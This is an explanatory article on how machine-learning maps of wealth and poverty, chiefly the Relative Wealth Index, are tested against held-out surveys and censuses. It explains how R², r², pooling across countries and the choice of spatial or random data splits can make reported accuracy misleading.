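# How machine-learning predictions are tested against independent surveys and censuses, and why reported accuracy can mislead

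## What does it mean to test a prediction on data the model has not seen?

A predictive map gives a value for every small area of a country or continent, including areas that nobody has measured. Researchers map wealth, poverty, population and vegetation this way by training a machine-learning model on measured places and then applying it everywhere else. *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty* (Jean, Burke and colleagues, 2016) uses "predict" to mean estimating something that nobody has observed directly, and the field follows this usage. A prediction in this sense need not be about the future.

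Mapmakers usually publish an accuracy figure with a map, most often R², the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions account for. They calculate it by comparing predictions with measurements they kept out of training. The figure can be high or low for reasons that have little to do with the map itself, such as which places the mapmakers kept out, who measured them and how large the areas were.

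Most of the examples below come from the Relative Wealth Index (RWI), a map by Chi, Fang and colleagues (2022) in *Microestimates of wealth for all low- and middle-income countries*. It covers 135 countries in squares 2.4 km wide and estimates how wealthy the people in each square are relative to the rest of their country.

### Why researchers predict wealth instead of measuring it

Governments in poorer countries measure living standards through censuses and household surveys. A census covers everyone and costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars in a typical African country, according to *Using satellite imagery to understand and promote sustainable development* (Burke, Driscoll and colleagues, 2020). A sample survey costs $1.5–2 million, which is still enough that many countries seldom run one. In half of African nations, at least six and a half years pass between nationally representative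 surveys of living standards.

Most wealth maps take their training data from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme that the United States funded from 1984. Abdel Ghany's *Written evidence* (2026) to a UK parliamentary committee counts more than 450 of these surveys in over 90 countries. Each takes 18 to 20 months from design to final report. According to the DHS Program's *DHS Methodology*, the organisers first draw a sample of small areas from census files and then a sample of households within each area. Each area, called a cluster, is roughly a village in the countryside or a neighbourhood in a town. In the Nigerian survey behind the RWI, for example, organisers interviewed 40,680 households in 899 clusters, about 45 per cluster.

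A sample of this kind gives reliable averages for the nation, for urban and rural areas separately, and for large regions. It provides very little information about a particular district, because most districts contain no cluster. The most recent Nigerian DHS that Chi and colleagues examined sampled only 13.8% of the country's wards, its smallest administrative units. In Togo, existing government surveys were representative of five regions but not of smaller areas.

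The supply of new surveys has also shrunk. The DHS programme lost its US funding in January 2025, while surveys for 25 countries were in progress. Abdel Ghany reports that emergency grants from the Gates Foundation and Bloomberg Philanthropies keep the archive open until June 2028 and pay to finish surveys in fewer than 15 countries. A model that could fill the gaps from satellite images would be valuable, provided that someone can check its predictions.

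### What the model has to reproduce

Income is hard to measure where few people earn formal wages, so the DHS records possessions and housing instead. Interviewers ask whether the household has electricity, a refrigerator, a television or a motorcycle, what the floor and roof are made of, and where the water comes from. The DHS Program's *wealth index* is a weighted sum of the answers. The weights are chosen by principal component analysis to spread households' scores as widely as possible. Answers that tend to go together, such as having a refrigerator and having a television, get large weights.

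Suppose that a quarter of households own a refrigerator. If owning one is coded as 1 and not owning one as 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. An owner's standardised value is (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and a non-owner's is −0.58. With a weight of 0.3, owning a refrigerator adds 0.52 to a household's score and lacking one subtracts 0.17. The wealth index is the sum of these contributions over all the answers (fifteen in the version Chi and colleagues used), rescaled so that each country has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

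Because of that rescaling, a score of zero means an average household for that country in that survey. Average households in Nepal and Nigeria both score zero even if one is wealthier, so scores can't be compared across countries or years. Some researchers avoid this problem by using the International Wealth Index, which runs from 0 for a household with none of the listed assets to 100 for one with all of them. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for about 70,000 clusters in 38 African countries.

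### The recipe, and how Chi and colleagues followed it

The method is much the same for any index. Each cluster's label, the value that the model should reproduce, is the average score of its households. The features, the numbers from which the model predicts the label, come from satellite images and other data that exist for every place. Training adjusts the model until its outputs are close to the labels. Researchers then make the map by running the trained model on the features of places that have no label.

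The University of Edinburgh's *Using Earth Observation and Machine Learning for poverty mapping* describes two ways of getting features out of images. One extracts recognizable features such as roads, buildings and vegetation. The other trains a neural network on raw images to find patterns associated with wealth. The second method can be more accurate, but it makes a village's predicted value harder to explain.

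Jean and colleagues set the pattern for the raw-image approach in 2016. They trained a network to estimate night-time brightness from daytime images, then used the features it had learned to estimate spending and wealth in survey clusters in five African countries. Satellite foundation models now do the same task. Developers first train these large networks on unlabelled images, then adapt them to a particular job with comparatively few labels, which here still come from household surveys and censuses. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) presents Tempov, which was pretrained on three million pairs of satellite images, each pair showing one settlement in two seasons, and then adapted to survey and census data. *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (Pettersson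 and Daoud, 2025) starts from Google's AlphaEarth model, which condenses the satellite record of a place into 64 numbers, and trains small networks on about 16,600 DHS clusters.

For the RWI, Chi and colleagues took the latest available DHS survey from each of 56 countries, which together covered 66,819 clusters and 1,457,315 households. They described each place with 112 features. A hundred of these come from satellite images. A neural network pretrained to predict the hashtags on Instagram photographs turns each image into 2,048 numbers, which the researchers compress to 100. The other twelve features include road density, elevation, rainfall, and counts of mobile-phone towers and devices from Facebook's data.

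To protect the people it interviews, the DHS randomly shifts the published locations of its survey clusters. Urban clusters move by up to 2 km and rural ones by up to 5 km, except for one rural cluster in a hundred, which moves by up to 10 km. Chi and colleagues could not tell which 2.4 km cell a village stood in, so they averaged the features over a block of cells around the published point, giving more weight to cells with more people. The block was two cells by two in towns and four by four in the countryside, so each rural label was matched to features from an area 9.6 km wide.

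They then trained a gradient-boosted tree model. A regression tree sorts clusters by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features (are there more than ten phone towers? is the road density below some value?) and predicts, for each final group, the average label of its training clusters. Boosting adds many trees together, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. Finally, the researchers ran the model on about 19.1 million populated cells. This last step matters for testing because the model had trained on blocks of four or sixteen cells but now produced values for single cells, including cells in 79 countries that had supplied no training clusters.

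Cells, blocks and districts are all spatial units, areas for which a researcher predicts or compares one value. A household belongs to several at once. In Togo, each household is in one of about 10,000 cells of 2.4 km, one of 387 cantons, one of 40 prefectures and one of five regions. A map can be accurate at one of these levels and inaccurate at another.

### Training data, held-out data and overfitting

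Training data are the clusters that researchers use to fit the model. Held-out data, or test data, are measurements that they keep out of training and use only to check the model's predictions. If a survey has 1,000 clusters, they might train on 800 and hold out 200.

Researchers hold out data to detect overfitting, which happens when a model reproduces the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the general relationship behind them. A decision tree with 31 successive questions can sort examples into as many as 2³¹ groups, about two billion, while the RWI's training data has only 66,819 clusters. Such a tree could put nearly every village in its own group and reproduce each village's survey score almost exactly, but it would predict poorly in villages it had not trained on. Chi and colleagues tried limits from 1 to 31 questions and kept the one that gave the smallest errors on held-out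 clusters.

Cross-validation uses all the data for testing without testing any model on examples it was trained on. The researcher splits the data into, say, five parts, trains a model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used once for testing. With 1,000 clusters, the five rounds give 1,000 test predictions, each from a model trained without the cluster it predicts.

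If researchers also use held-out data to choose settings, such as the depth of the trees, those data have had some influence on the model. Pettersson and Daoud deal with this by splitting their surveys into five groups, using three for training, one for choosing among versions of the model and one only for testing. Machine-learning papers call the group used for choosing "validation" data, but papers on poverty maps often use "validation" to mean a comparison with another organisation's survey. Independent data are held-out data that come from another survey, census or organisation, and most held-out data are not of this kind.

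### Five tests, from easy to hard

"Data the model has not seen" can be very similar to the training data or very different from it. A held-out village may be 3 km from a training village and surveyed by the same interviewers in the same month, or it may be in another country and covered by a census taken in another decade with a different questionnaire.

The easiest test is to hold out random clusters from the training survey. A model that had only memorized its training villages would fail, so a pass rules out the crudest overfitting. But a random draw scatters the test villages among the training villages, and neighbouring villages share roads, soils, markets and usually a similar level of wealth. A flexible model can therefore score well by matching each test village to a nearby training village.

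To test on distant clusters, researchers train the model on one part of a country and test it on another. Without nearby training clusters to help, the model predicts well only if the relationship between features and wealth holds over some distance. This test is closer to the map's actual task, because most of the map's cells are far from any cluster.

Distant districts still share a national government, building habits and a survey year with the training data. Metal roofs might mark out the better-off villages across the whole of one country and be nearly universal in another. No test inside the first country would reveal this problem, but testing on a country left out of training can. For the RWI, this test resembles making predictions for the 79 countries without training clusters. Because the DHS wealth index has a mean of zero in every country, the test measures only how well the model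 predicts who is richer or poorer within the country left out, not whether it would place that country correctly against its neighbours.

In all the tests so far, the DHS has supplied both the training labels and the data used to check the predictions. If its questionnaire misses some form of wealth, a model trained on the DHS will miss it too, and the test will not reveal the error. Comparing the map with a different survey or a census exposes such errors. Chi and colleagues used public census records from 15 countries, where they had to build a wealth index from 13 assets because the records lacked data on motorcycles and rooms. They also obtained government surveys from Togo and Nigeria and household data from GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor families in Kenya. These last three sources record each household's actual location, so they can be used to check single 2.4 km cells,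 which the DHS's shifted coordinates do not allow.

A test on independent data is not harder in every respect. The RWI model's makers compared it with a Nigerian government survey it had not seen, but it had already trained on those 899 clusters from the same country. Disagreement with independent data can also be hard to interpret. GiveDirectly's questions cover education and consumption as well as possessions, so a map of asset wealth could differ from its scores without being wrong about assets.

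Predicting for a later year is the last and probably the hardest test. Hills, coastlines and the location of the capital help a model tell rich places from poor ones in any single year, but they don't help it find the places that have since become richer. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained models on Malawi's 2008 census, ran them on images from a decade later and compared the output with the 2018 census. They did the same in Mozambique with censuses from 2007 and 2017. Few countries have the two rounds of data on the same places that this requires. Chi and colleagues trained the RWI on surveys from as far back as 2000 and on features mostly from 2018, and they recommend it more for studying lasting differences in wealth than for studying how poverty changes.

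## What does "explains 70% of the variation" measure?

Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*, report that their models "can explain 70% of the variation" in the wealth of African villages in countries left out of the training data. Most wealth maps are published with a similar figure. "Explain" is a statistical term here and has nothing to do with causes. The percentage compares the model's prediction errors with how much the measured places differ from one another, so it depends on the places as well as the model. Researchers also calculate it in two ways, which can give very different results for the same map.

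### R², r² and root-mean-square error

Suppose a tester has measurements y for n places, with average ȳ, and a prediction ŷ for each place. The coefficient of determination is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

The upper sum adds up the squared prediction errors. The lower sum adds up the squared errors from giving every place the average value. R² is 1 when every prediction is exact and 0 when the predictions do no better than the average. Despite its name, R² is not a square, and it is negative when the predictions do worse than the average. Zheng and colleagues obtained −0.71 when they compared the wealth recorded in Mozambique's 2007 census with that in its 2017 census. The squared differences between the two censuses added up to 1.71 times the lower sum, so giving every place the average value would have predicted wealth in 2017 better than the 2007 census did.

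The squared correlation, r², starts from Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(y − ȳ)(ŷ − p̄) / √[Σ(y − ȳ)² × Σ(ŷ − p̄)²]

where p̄ is the average prediction. Squaring r gives the R² that the predictions would reach if someone first drew the best straight line through a scatterplot of predictions and measurements, then used the line to correct them. It lies between 0 and 1.

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is √[Σ(y − ŷ)² / n]. It gives a typical error size, in the same units as the measurements, with large errors counting for more than small ones.

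If four villages have measured wealth of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a map predicts 2, 3, 4 and 5, every error is 1 and the squared errors add up to 4. The average measurement is 2.5, and the squared distances from it are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which add up to 5. R² is therefore 1 − 4/5, or 0.2. Each prediction is exactly 1 higher than the measurement, so the two are perfectly correlated and r² is 1. The table compares this map with three others for the same villages. Its last column is the correlation between the villages' measured and predicted ranks.

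| Predictions for villages measured at 1, 2, 3, 4 | R² | r² | RMSE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0 | undefined | 1.12 | undefined |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | −485 | 1 | 24.6 | 1 |

The maps in the top two rows have the same R² and RMSE, but an aid agency looking for the poorest village would find it with the map that is too high everywhere and miss it with the map that swaps neighbours.

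R² is one minus the ratio of the squared RMSE to the variance of the measurements, so the RMSE is √(1 − R²) times their standard deviation. That is 0.55 standard deviations at an R² of 0.7 and 0.32 at an R² of 0.9. A map that explains 70% of the variation therefore has a typical error more than half as large as the typical difference between a place and the average.

### When the level or the scale is wrong

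The gap between r² and R² has an exact form. Let m be the average prediction minus the average measurement, divided by the standard deviation of the measurements. Let k be the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the measurements. Then

R² = r² − m² − (k − r)²

The m² term is the penalty for predicting too high or too low overall, and the other term is the penalty for spreading the predictions too widely or too narrowly. For the predictions 2, 3, 4 and 5, m² is 0.8 and the spread is right, which gives 0.2 again.

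Marty and Duhaut (2024), in *Global poverty estimation using private and public sector big data sources*, found a real case almost as extreme. They predicted wealth in 59 countries, using for each country a model trained on all the others. In Sierra Leone, r² was 0.7 but R² was only 0.21, because the predictions were systematically too high. If this bias explains the whole gap between r² and R², the predictions were too high by an average of 0.7 standard deviations.

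Zheng and colleagues report both R² and r² for Tempov, their satellite foundation model. When they trained one model on surveys from all over Africa, including other places in the test country, R² was 0.63 and r² was 0.68. Models specialised for single countries scored almost the same, at 0.64 and 0.68. When they left the test country out of training, r² stayed above 0.65. They give the matching R² only in a chart, and write in the text that "absolute baseline calibration presents cross-border challenges". The r² supports using Tempov to see which parts of an unsurveyed country are richer or poorer. Anyone who wants to compare that country with its neighbours needs the R², which can be far lower than r², as it was in Sierra Leone.

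For some comparisons, only r² makes sense. The RWI is on the scale of the DHS wealth index, while the census index that Chi and colleagues used to test it has its own scale in each country. Subtracting one from the other is meaningless, and so is an R² calculated from the differences. In the last row of the table, a perfect map in different units has an R² of −485. *Strengths and limitations of relative wealth indices derived from big data*, a 2023 study of Indonesia, also points out that the RWI's values are not absolute quantities.

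Chi and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line between the RWI and each independent measure and reported the line's R², which equals r² when there is only one predictor. Their census and household-survey results are all r² values, although they print them as "R²". Many papers use that symbol for both quantities, so readers have to check whether the researchers fitted a line before calculating it.

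Even when the units match, r² can hide a difference in level, because raising every estimate by the same proportion leaves r² unchanged. Chi and colleagues also converted the RWI into dollars and compared it with regional GDP per person in 30 rich countries. The r² was 0.59, but the dollar estimates were generally higher than the official figures, and the fitted line had a slope of 1.35. They attribute this to the World Bank's national GDP figures, which they used for the conversion and which are higher than the OECD's regional figures.

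R² reflects errors of scale, but it is highest when predictions vary less than the truth, because the term (k − r)² is zero when k equals r, and r is less than 1 for any imperfect map. With an r² of 0.7, R² is highest when the predictions' standard deviation is 84% of the true one. Such a map rates the poorest villages too high and the richest too low, and models trained to minimise squared error tend to produce maps like this.

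Ratledge, Cadamuro and colleagues (2021), in *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact*, ran into this problem when they used predicted wealth to measure how much new power lines had benefited villages in Uganda. They changed the training procedure to penalise bias within each fifth of the wealth distribution. This lowered r² to 0.63, but the estimated benefit of electricity rose from 0.13 to 0.22 units of their wealth index, and only the higher estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. The model with the lower r² was better for their purpose because, in their simulations, compressed predictions shrank such estimates towards zero.

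### The same errors look worse where places are alike

R² divides squared error by variance, so it depends on which places are tested. Suppose a map's mean squared error is 0.4 of the national variance in wealth. Its R² for the whole country is 0.6. If the same map has errors of the same size in a region with half the national variance, its R² there is 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 0.2. In a region with only 0.3 of the national variance, R² is −0.33, although the RMSE is the same in all three tests.

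This makes it hard to compare countries by R² or r². Marty and Duhaut's model explained 55% of the variation in village wealth in the average country, ranging from 14% to 85%, and did better in countries where wealth varied more. They welcome this, since a map is more useful where places differ. But some of the pattern would appear even if the model's errors were the same size everywhere. With a mean squared error of 0.3, R² is 0.4 in a country where wealth has a variance of 0.5, and 0.7 where the variance is 1.

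The percentage also depends on whether the variation is measured among households or among area averages. Chi and colleagues write that their model explains 56–70% of the variation in household-level wealth, but they trained and cross-validated it on village averages, which leave out differences between households in the same village. In Togo, their Relative Wealth Index explained 76% of the variation among the averages of 2.4 km cells and 60% of the variation among individual households. Averaging over larger areas usually raises the figure further.

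The RWI explained the least variation in a test in a small part of Kenya. GiveDirectly had surveyed 5,703 households in Kilifi and Bomet counties, usually covering every household in a village. Chi and colleagues averaged the households' scores within each 2.4 km cell, which gave 44 cells in three separate areas of 10, 26 and 8 cells. The correlation between the RWI and the average score was 0.46, so the RWI explained 21% of the variation. Within the three areas, the correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.78. The RWI had explained 50% of the variation across 2,446 cells in Nigeria and 76% across 922 cells in Togo.

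Chi and colleagues give two reasons for the low figure. First, the 44 cells lie close together in a few similar villages, and the variance of the RWI among them is 0.05, compared with 0.10 across Kenya. Second, GiveDirectly's score uses ten questions to estimate how likely a household is to be poor, rather than measuring wealth with an index.

A rough calculation shows how much the narrow range could matter. No one has GiveDirectly's score for the whole country, so the two variances describe the map's own values. If the score rose with the RWI at the same rate everywhere, with the same scatter around the line, doubling the variance of the RWI would double the explained part of the variation and leave the unexplained part unchanged. The ratio of explained to unexplained variation, 21 to 79 among the 44 cells, would become 42 to 79, and r² would be 42/121, or 0.35. That is clearly higher than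 0.21 but still well below the results in Nigeria and Togo.

Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the questionnaire, which asks about consumption as well as assets. Filmer and Pritchett, cited by Chi and colleagues, compared households' assets with their consumption within single surveys and found rank correlations from 0.43 in Pakistan to 0.64 in Nepal. Marty and Duhaut found that an asset index explained at most 66% of the variation in consumption in six countries. Neither study covers the Kenyan score, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the questionnaire and how much from the map's errors.

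The test is also small. If the 44 cells are treated as independent, a correlation of 0.46 gives a standard 95% interval for the true correlation of about 0.19 to 0.67, or an r² of 0.04 to 0.44. Neighbouring cells are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The data support Chi and colleagues' modest conclusion that the map roughly separates richer from poorer neighbourhoods in these places, but they are too few to show whether it does so well.

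The summary of *Micro-estimates of wealth for all low- and middle-income countries* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2022) on Meta's research site lists the Kenyan survey among four independent tests and gives the variation explained in those data as "50-86 percent". The Kenyan result of 21% is below that range.

### Pooling countries

Many papers report one figure for places in many countries. A tester can calculate it separately for each country and take the average, or put all the places together and calculate it once. Take two countries with three villages each:

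| | Measured | Predicted | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 0 |
| Country B | 11, 12, 13 | 12, 11, 13 | 0 |
| Both together | all six | all six | 0.97 |

Within each country, the map's predictions are no more accurate than using the national average for every village, and they rank the poorest village second-poorest. Pooling the villages adds the large difference between the countries to the variance, and the map predicts that difference correctly. The squared errors still add up to 4, but the squared distances from the average now add up to 154.

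Pooling can also lower the figure. Suppose the measurements in two countries have no common scale, and the three villages in each country have measured scores of −1, 0 and 1. If the map predicts −1, 0 and 1 in one country and −3, 0 and 3 in the other, r² is 1 in each country but 0.8 when the six villages are pooled, because no single line fits both countries.

Published results follow this pattern. Marty and Duhaut built a wealth index with the same meaning in all 59 countries. *High-Resolution Poverty Maps in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Lee and Braithwaite, 2020) also used an index with the same meaning across countries, switching to the International Wealth Index after poor results in predicting the DHS index across borders. GDP per person has a common unit too, but the census indices used to test the RWI don't share one.

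| Test | Common scale across countries? | Average of separate countries | All places pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marty and Duhaut, surveys in 59 countries | Yes | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Lee and Braithwaite, surveys in 25 African countries | Yes | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Chi and colleagues, GDP in 30 rich countries | Yes | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Chi and colleagues, censuses in 15 countries | No | 0.86 | 0.72 |

Pooling the countries in the calculation may not explain the whole difference between Lee and Braithwaite's two figures, because they trained a separate model for each country to get the 0.88 and one model on all 25 countries to get the 0.92. In the census test, a simple average also gives every country the same weight, however many census units it has. *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2021), the earlier version of the RWI article, lists results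 by country that range from 0.54 in Venezuela, which has 158 census units, to 0.96 in Haiti, which has 28.

Which model looks better can depend on whether scores are averaged across countries or calculated on the pooled data. Marty and Duhaut compared their results for African countries with those of Yeh and colleagues. Yeh and colleagues scored higher on the country average (0.70 against 0.60), but Marty and Duhaut scored higher on the pooled data (0.75 against 0.67).

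Chi and colleagues reported that the RWI model explained 71% of the variation in 23 African countries, compared with 67% for Yeh and colleagues' model. According to Marty and Duhaut's comparison, the 67% is a pooled figure, and the country average for Yeh and colleagues' model is 70%. If the 71% is also a country average, as Chi and colleagues' other cross-validation figures are, the RWI model's lead is about one point.

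A pooled figure can also change little when accuracy in one country drops sharply. When Ratledge and colleagues trained their model without any Ugandan data, r² fell from 0.63 to 0.61 for Africa as a whole, but from 0.63 to 0.50 within Uganda, the country whose power lines they were studying.

### Mixing towns with countryside, and weighting by population

Towns are usually much richer than villages, so putting them in one test raises the score, just as pooling a rich country with a poor one does. Chi and colleagues report that much of the RWI model's performance comes from telling urban places from rural ones, although it also detects differences in wealth within each group. Marty and Duhaut's model explained 64% of the variation across all survey clusters, but 43% among urban clusters alone and 49% among rural ones.

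These figures are consistent if about a third of the variation is between urban and rural areas. The model leaves 36% of the total variation unexplained, and on average 54% of the variation within each group. If the errors are the same in both calculations, the variation within the groups must be about 0.36/0.54, or two-thirds, of the total. A map that gave all towns one value and all villages another would explain the remaining third without distinguishing any village from any other. For the model by Yeh and colleagues, Marty and Duhaut list a pooled r² of 0.67 for all African clusters, but only 0.32 each for urban and rural clusters. The rural figure is the relevant one for an agency choosing between villages in a rural district.

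Weighting by population also changes R². For example, if four rural districts of 100,000 people each have measured wealth of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and predicted wealth of 2, 1, 4 and 3, their R² is 0.2. Adding a capital with 600,000 people and a measured wealth of 10, which the map predicts correctly, raises R² to 0.92 when each district counts equally and 0.97 when each is weighted by population. If the map instead predicts 7 for the capital, R² is 0.74 unweighted and 0.59 weighted. Weighting makes R² depend heavily on how accurate the map is in a few large cities.

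Chi and colleagues weighted by population when they tested the map against censuses and the surveys from Togo and Nigeria. This is appropriate for judging how well the map serves the average person. A researcher studying remote areas would want to know how well it serves the average place, which can't be calculated from the population-weighted figure.

Researchers also use weights in training. Chi and colleagues trained models with and without the cluster weights that the DHS supplies. The average R² across countries was 0.54 with the weights and 0.56 without. Although these scores were almost the same, the two models' predictions had a correlation of 0.9, so about a fifth of the variation in one map was not shared with the other.

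### Errors in natural units, and the order of places

Root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is in the same units as the measurements, can differ between places that have the same R². Suppose that predictions of the International Wealth Index have an R² of 0.7 in two countries, but village wealth has a standard deviation of 20 points in one and 10 in the other. The RMSE is about 11 points in the first country and 5.5 in the second. If a programme uses the predictions to find every village below 30 points, it will make many more mistakes near that line in the first country.

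The 2021 version of the RWI article lists mean squared errors for countries with DHS surveys, in units where the standard deviation of households' scores is 1. They are 0.28 in Benin, 0.39 in Angola and 0.55 in Albania, which gives RMSEs of 0.53, 0.62 and 0.74. If scores followed a normal distribution, an error of 0.62 would move a household from the middle of Angola's wealth ranking to about the 73rd percentile.

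The median squared error in Albania is 0.20, so half of the errors there are smaller than 0.45. The mean squared error is much higher because some places have very large errors. R² and the RMSE both use the mean, so neither separates typical errors from rare large ones.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, uses only the order of places. The tester replaces each measurement and each prediction with its rank, then calculates Pearson's r from the ranks. It therefore works for measures on different scales, such as the RWI and a census index, and the relationship doesn't need to be a straight line. It is also less sensitive than Pearson's r to a single extreme place. In the example where the map gets the capital right, Pearson's r is 0.96 and the rank correlation is 0.8. Among the four rural districts alone, both are 0.6.

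Zheng and colleagues treat a high r² as evidence that a model preserves the order of places. It usually is, but it doesn't guarantee the order is right. In the example with countries A and B, the pooled r² is 0.97, yet the map misidentifies the poorest village in each country. Rank correlation within each country tests order more directly, but it counts a mix-up between two rich districts as heavily as one between two poor districts, and it gives no extra weight when the two places differ greatly in wealth.

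## How should data be split into training and test sets when places resemble their neighbours?

Any measure of accuracy also depends on which places the tester held out. Nearby places tend to be more alike than distant ones, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Chi and colleagues give the example of a town that covers two neighbouring cells of their map. If one cell is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a flexible model can learn to detect the town and predict the same wealth for the test cell.

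A tree model doesn't need coordinates to do this. Elevation and rainfall change slowly across a country, so a few yes-or-no questions about them can single out one town and its surroundings. The RWI's features make neighbours look even more alike than they are, because Chi and colleagues averaged them over blocks of land that can overlap. The blocks for rural clusters are 9.6 km wide, so if one cluster's published location is 4.8 km due east of another's, their blocks have half their cells in common.

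Suppose that village wealth in a country has a variance of 1. Roads, roofs and other visible features account for 0.5 of it, in the same way everywhere. Another 0.3 comes from local conditions, such as a mine or a good market that makes all the villages around it richer than villages elsewhere with the same roads and roofs. The remaining 0.2 is specific to each village. If the model trained on a village in the same locality as the test village, it can predict at most the first two parts, so R² is at most 0.8. If it had no training village there, it can predict only the part that visible features explain, so R² is at most 0.5. Both scores are correct for the same model, and the split determines which one the tester reports.

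### Three ways to split the same surveys

Chi and colleagues tested the RWI model with three kinds of cross-validation. Togo, whose DHS has 330 clusters, shows how each one works.

For random cross-validation, Chi and colleagues shuffled a country's clusters, divided them into five equal groups and held out each group in turn. In Togo, each round trained the model on 264 clusters and tested it on the other 66. Neighbourhoods of the capital, Lomé, would appear in all five groups, so the model would nearly always have trained on some of them when it predicted the others. Earlier researchers used this method most often, and Chi and colleagues warn that it can substantially overestimate performance.

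Spatial cross-validation usually divides the map into blocks, perhaps 100 km wide, and holds out all the clusters in a block together. Clusters on either side of a block's edge are still neighbours, so some testers also discard the training clusters in a buffer strip around the test block. Chi and colleagues instead picked a random cell in the country, trained on the nine-tenths of the data nearest to it and tested on the farthest tenth, with no buffer between the two. They did this ten times per country.

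In Togo, this gives 297 training clusters and 33 test clusters. The farthest tenth always lies towards an edge of the country, so this test seldom covers the middle. Togo is long and narrow, with Lomé, the capital, at its southern end. If the random cell falls in the north, the test set is Lomé and its surroundings, and the model has to predict the wealth of a large city without having trained on one.

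In leave-one-country-out cross-validation, Chi and colleagues trained a model on clusters from 55 countries and tested it on the 56th. If Togo were the test country, the model would be trained on the other countries' 66,489 clusters and tested on all 330 of Togo's.

Chi and colleagues report that their model explains 56–70% of the variation, a range that comes from these different splits. The bottom is the average for spatial cross-validation across the 56 countries, and the top is evidently the average for random splits, which they single out as overstating accuracy. So changing the split moved the reported accuracy by 14 percentage points, with the same surveys, features and type of model. That is several times the RWI model's lead over the model by Yeh and colleagues.

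The leave-one-country-out average is between those two figures. In the 2021 version of their article, Chi and colleagues called it a slight decline from the 67% that Yeh and colleagues had reported for Africa. They suggested that it was lower because the African countries were more alike than the full set of 56. The RWI model's higher score in those African countries fits that explanation.

A model does better in a country it has never trained on than at the far edge of one it has, probably mainly because the test places vary more in wealth when they span a whole country. They include the capital, smaller towns and the remotest villages, whereas the farthest tenth of a country may be almost entirely countryside. As in the Kenyan test, R² is lower where places differ less, even if the errors are no larger. The size of the training set probably matters less. Under spatial cross-validation,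 models trained on all the countries together averaged an R² of 0.56, only slightly better than the 0.54 for models trained on the target country alone.

Each figure therefore applies to a different situation. The 70% applies to places scattered among surveyed ones, as the survey's own clusters are. The 56% applies to the outer parts of surveyed countries, where the model has no training data nearby. The leave-one-country-out figure measures how well the model separates richer from poorer places in a country that had no survey, when 55 other countries have surveys.

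### Re-testing published maps

Ecologists had the same problem with maps of vegetation and soil life. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) reviews two studies that made it widely known. Ploton and colleagues (2020) predicted the biomass of forests in central Africa (the weight of their living vegetation above ground). R² was 0.53 with random splits and 0.14 when they kept the test forests apart from the training forests. Ludwig and colleagues (2023) re-tested other researchers' published global maps. R² fell from 0.46 to 0.19 for the abundance of nematodes (tiny soil worms) and from 0.62 to 0.30 for specific leaf area (the area of a leaf divided by its dry weight).

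| Map | R², random split | R², spatial split | Typical error, spatial ÷ random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest biomass, central Africa | 0.53 | 0.14 | 1.35 |
| Soil nematodes, global | 0.46 | 0.19 | 1.22 |
| Specific leaf area, global | 0.62 | 0.30 | 1.36 |
| RWI, average of 56 countries | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1.21 |

The last column gives the ratio of the root-mean-square errors, assuming that the measurements vary equally in both tests. For biomass, R² fell from 0.53 to 0.14, so the unexplained share of the variance rose from 0.47 to 0.86 and the error grew by a factor of √(0.86/0.47), or about 1.35. This is a smaller change than the drop in R² suggests, but an R² of 0.14 still means that the map was barely better than assigning the average biomass to every forest.

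*Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image—label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (Parajuli, Dahal and Dahal, 2026) reports that random splits remain the norm for training neural networks on overhead images. Parajuli, Dahal and Dahal marked six kinds of land use on 408 satellite image tiles covering 202 km² of Nepal's capital region, then trained networks of five designs to do the same. They scored the networks by mean intersection over union, which is the area that both the network and the annotators assigned to a class, divided by the area that either assigned to it, averaged over the classes.

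The tiles' coordinates were lost, so Parajuli and colleagues used the tiles' export order as a stand-in for location. Two consecutive tiles were about half as different in land use as two random tiles. They then held out blocks of consecutive tiles and dropped the two training tiles next to each block. This lowered the score by up to 0.095 compared with random splits, which was more than the difference between the network designs. A reader who compared one design's random-split score with another's block-split score could easily pick the worse design.

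Parajuli and colleagues' blocks also differed in land use. Homes covered 31% of the land in one test block and 74% in another, and only three of one block's 136 tiles contained a river. A lower score on a block can therefore come from its distance to the training data or from an unusual mix of land uses. They report both splits and treat them as bounds on the true performance.

### The dispute over spatial splits

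Roberts and colleagues (2017) and Ploton and colleagues argue that a test is reliable only if the test data are independent of the training data, meaning far enough away that the resemblance between neighbours has disappeared. To find that distance, a researcher takes many pairs of places, calculates half the squared difference between the two measurements in each pair, and plots the average against the distance between the places. The resulting curve, called a variogram, rises with distance until it levels off, at a distance called the range of autocorrelation. Under this approach, blocks or buffers should be at least that wide.

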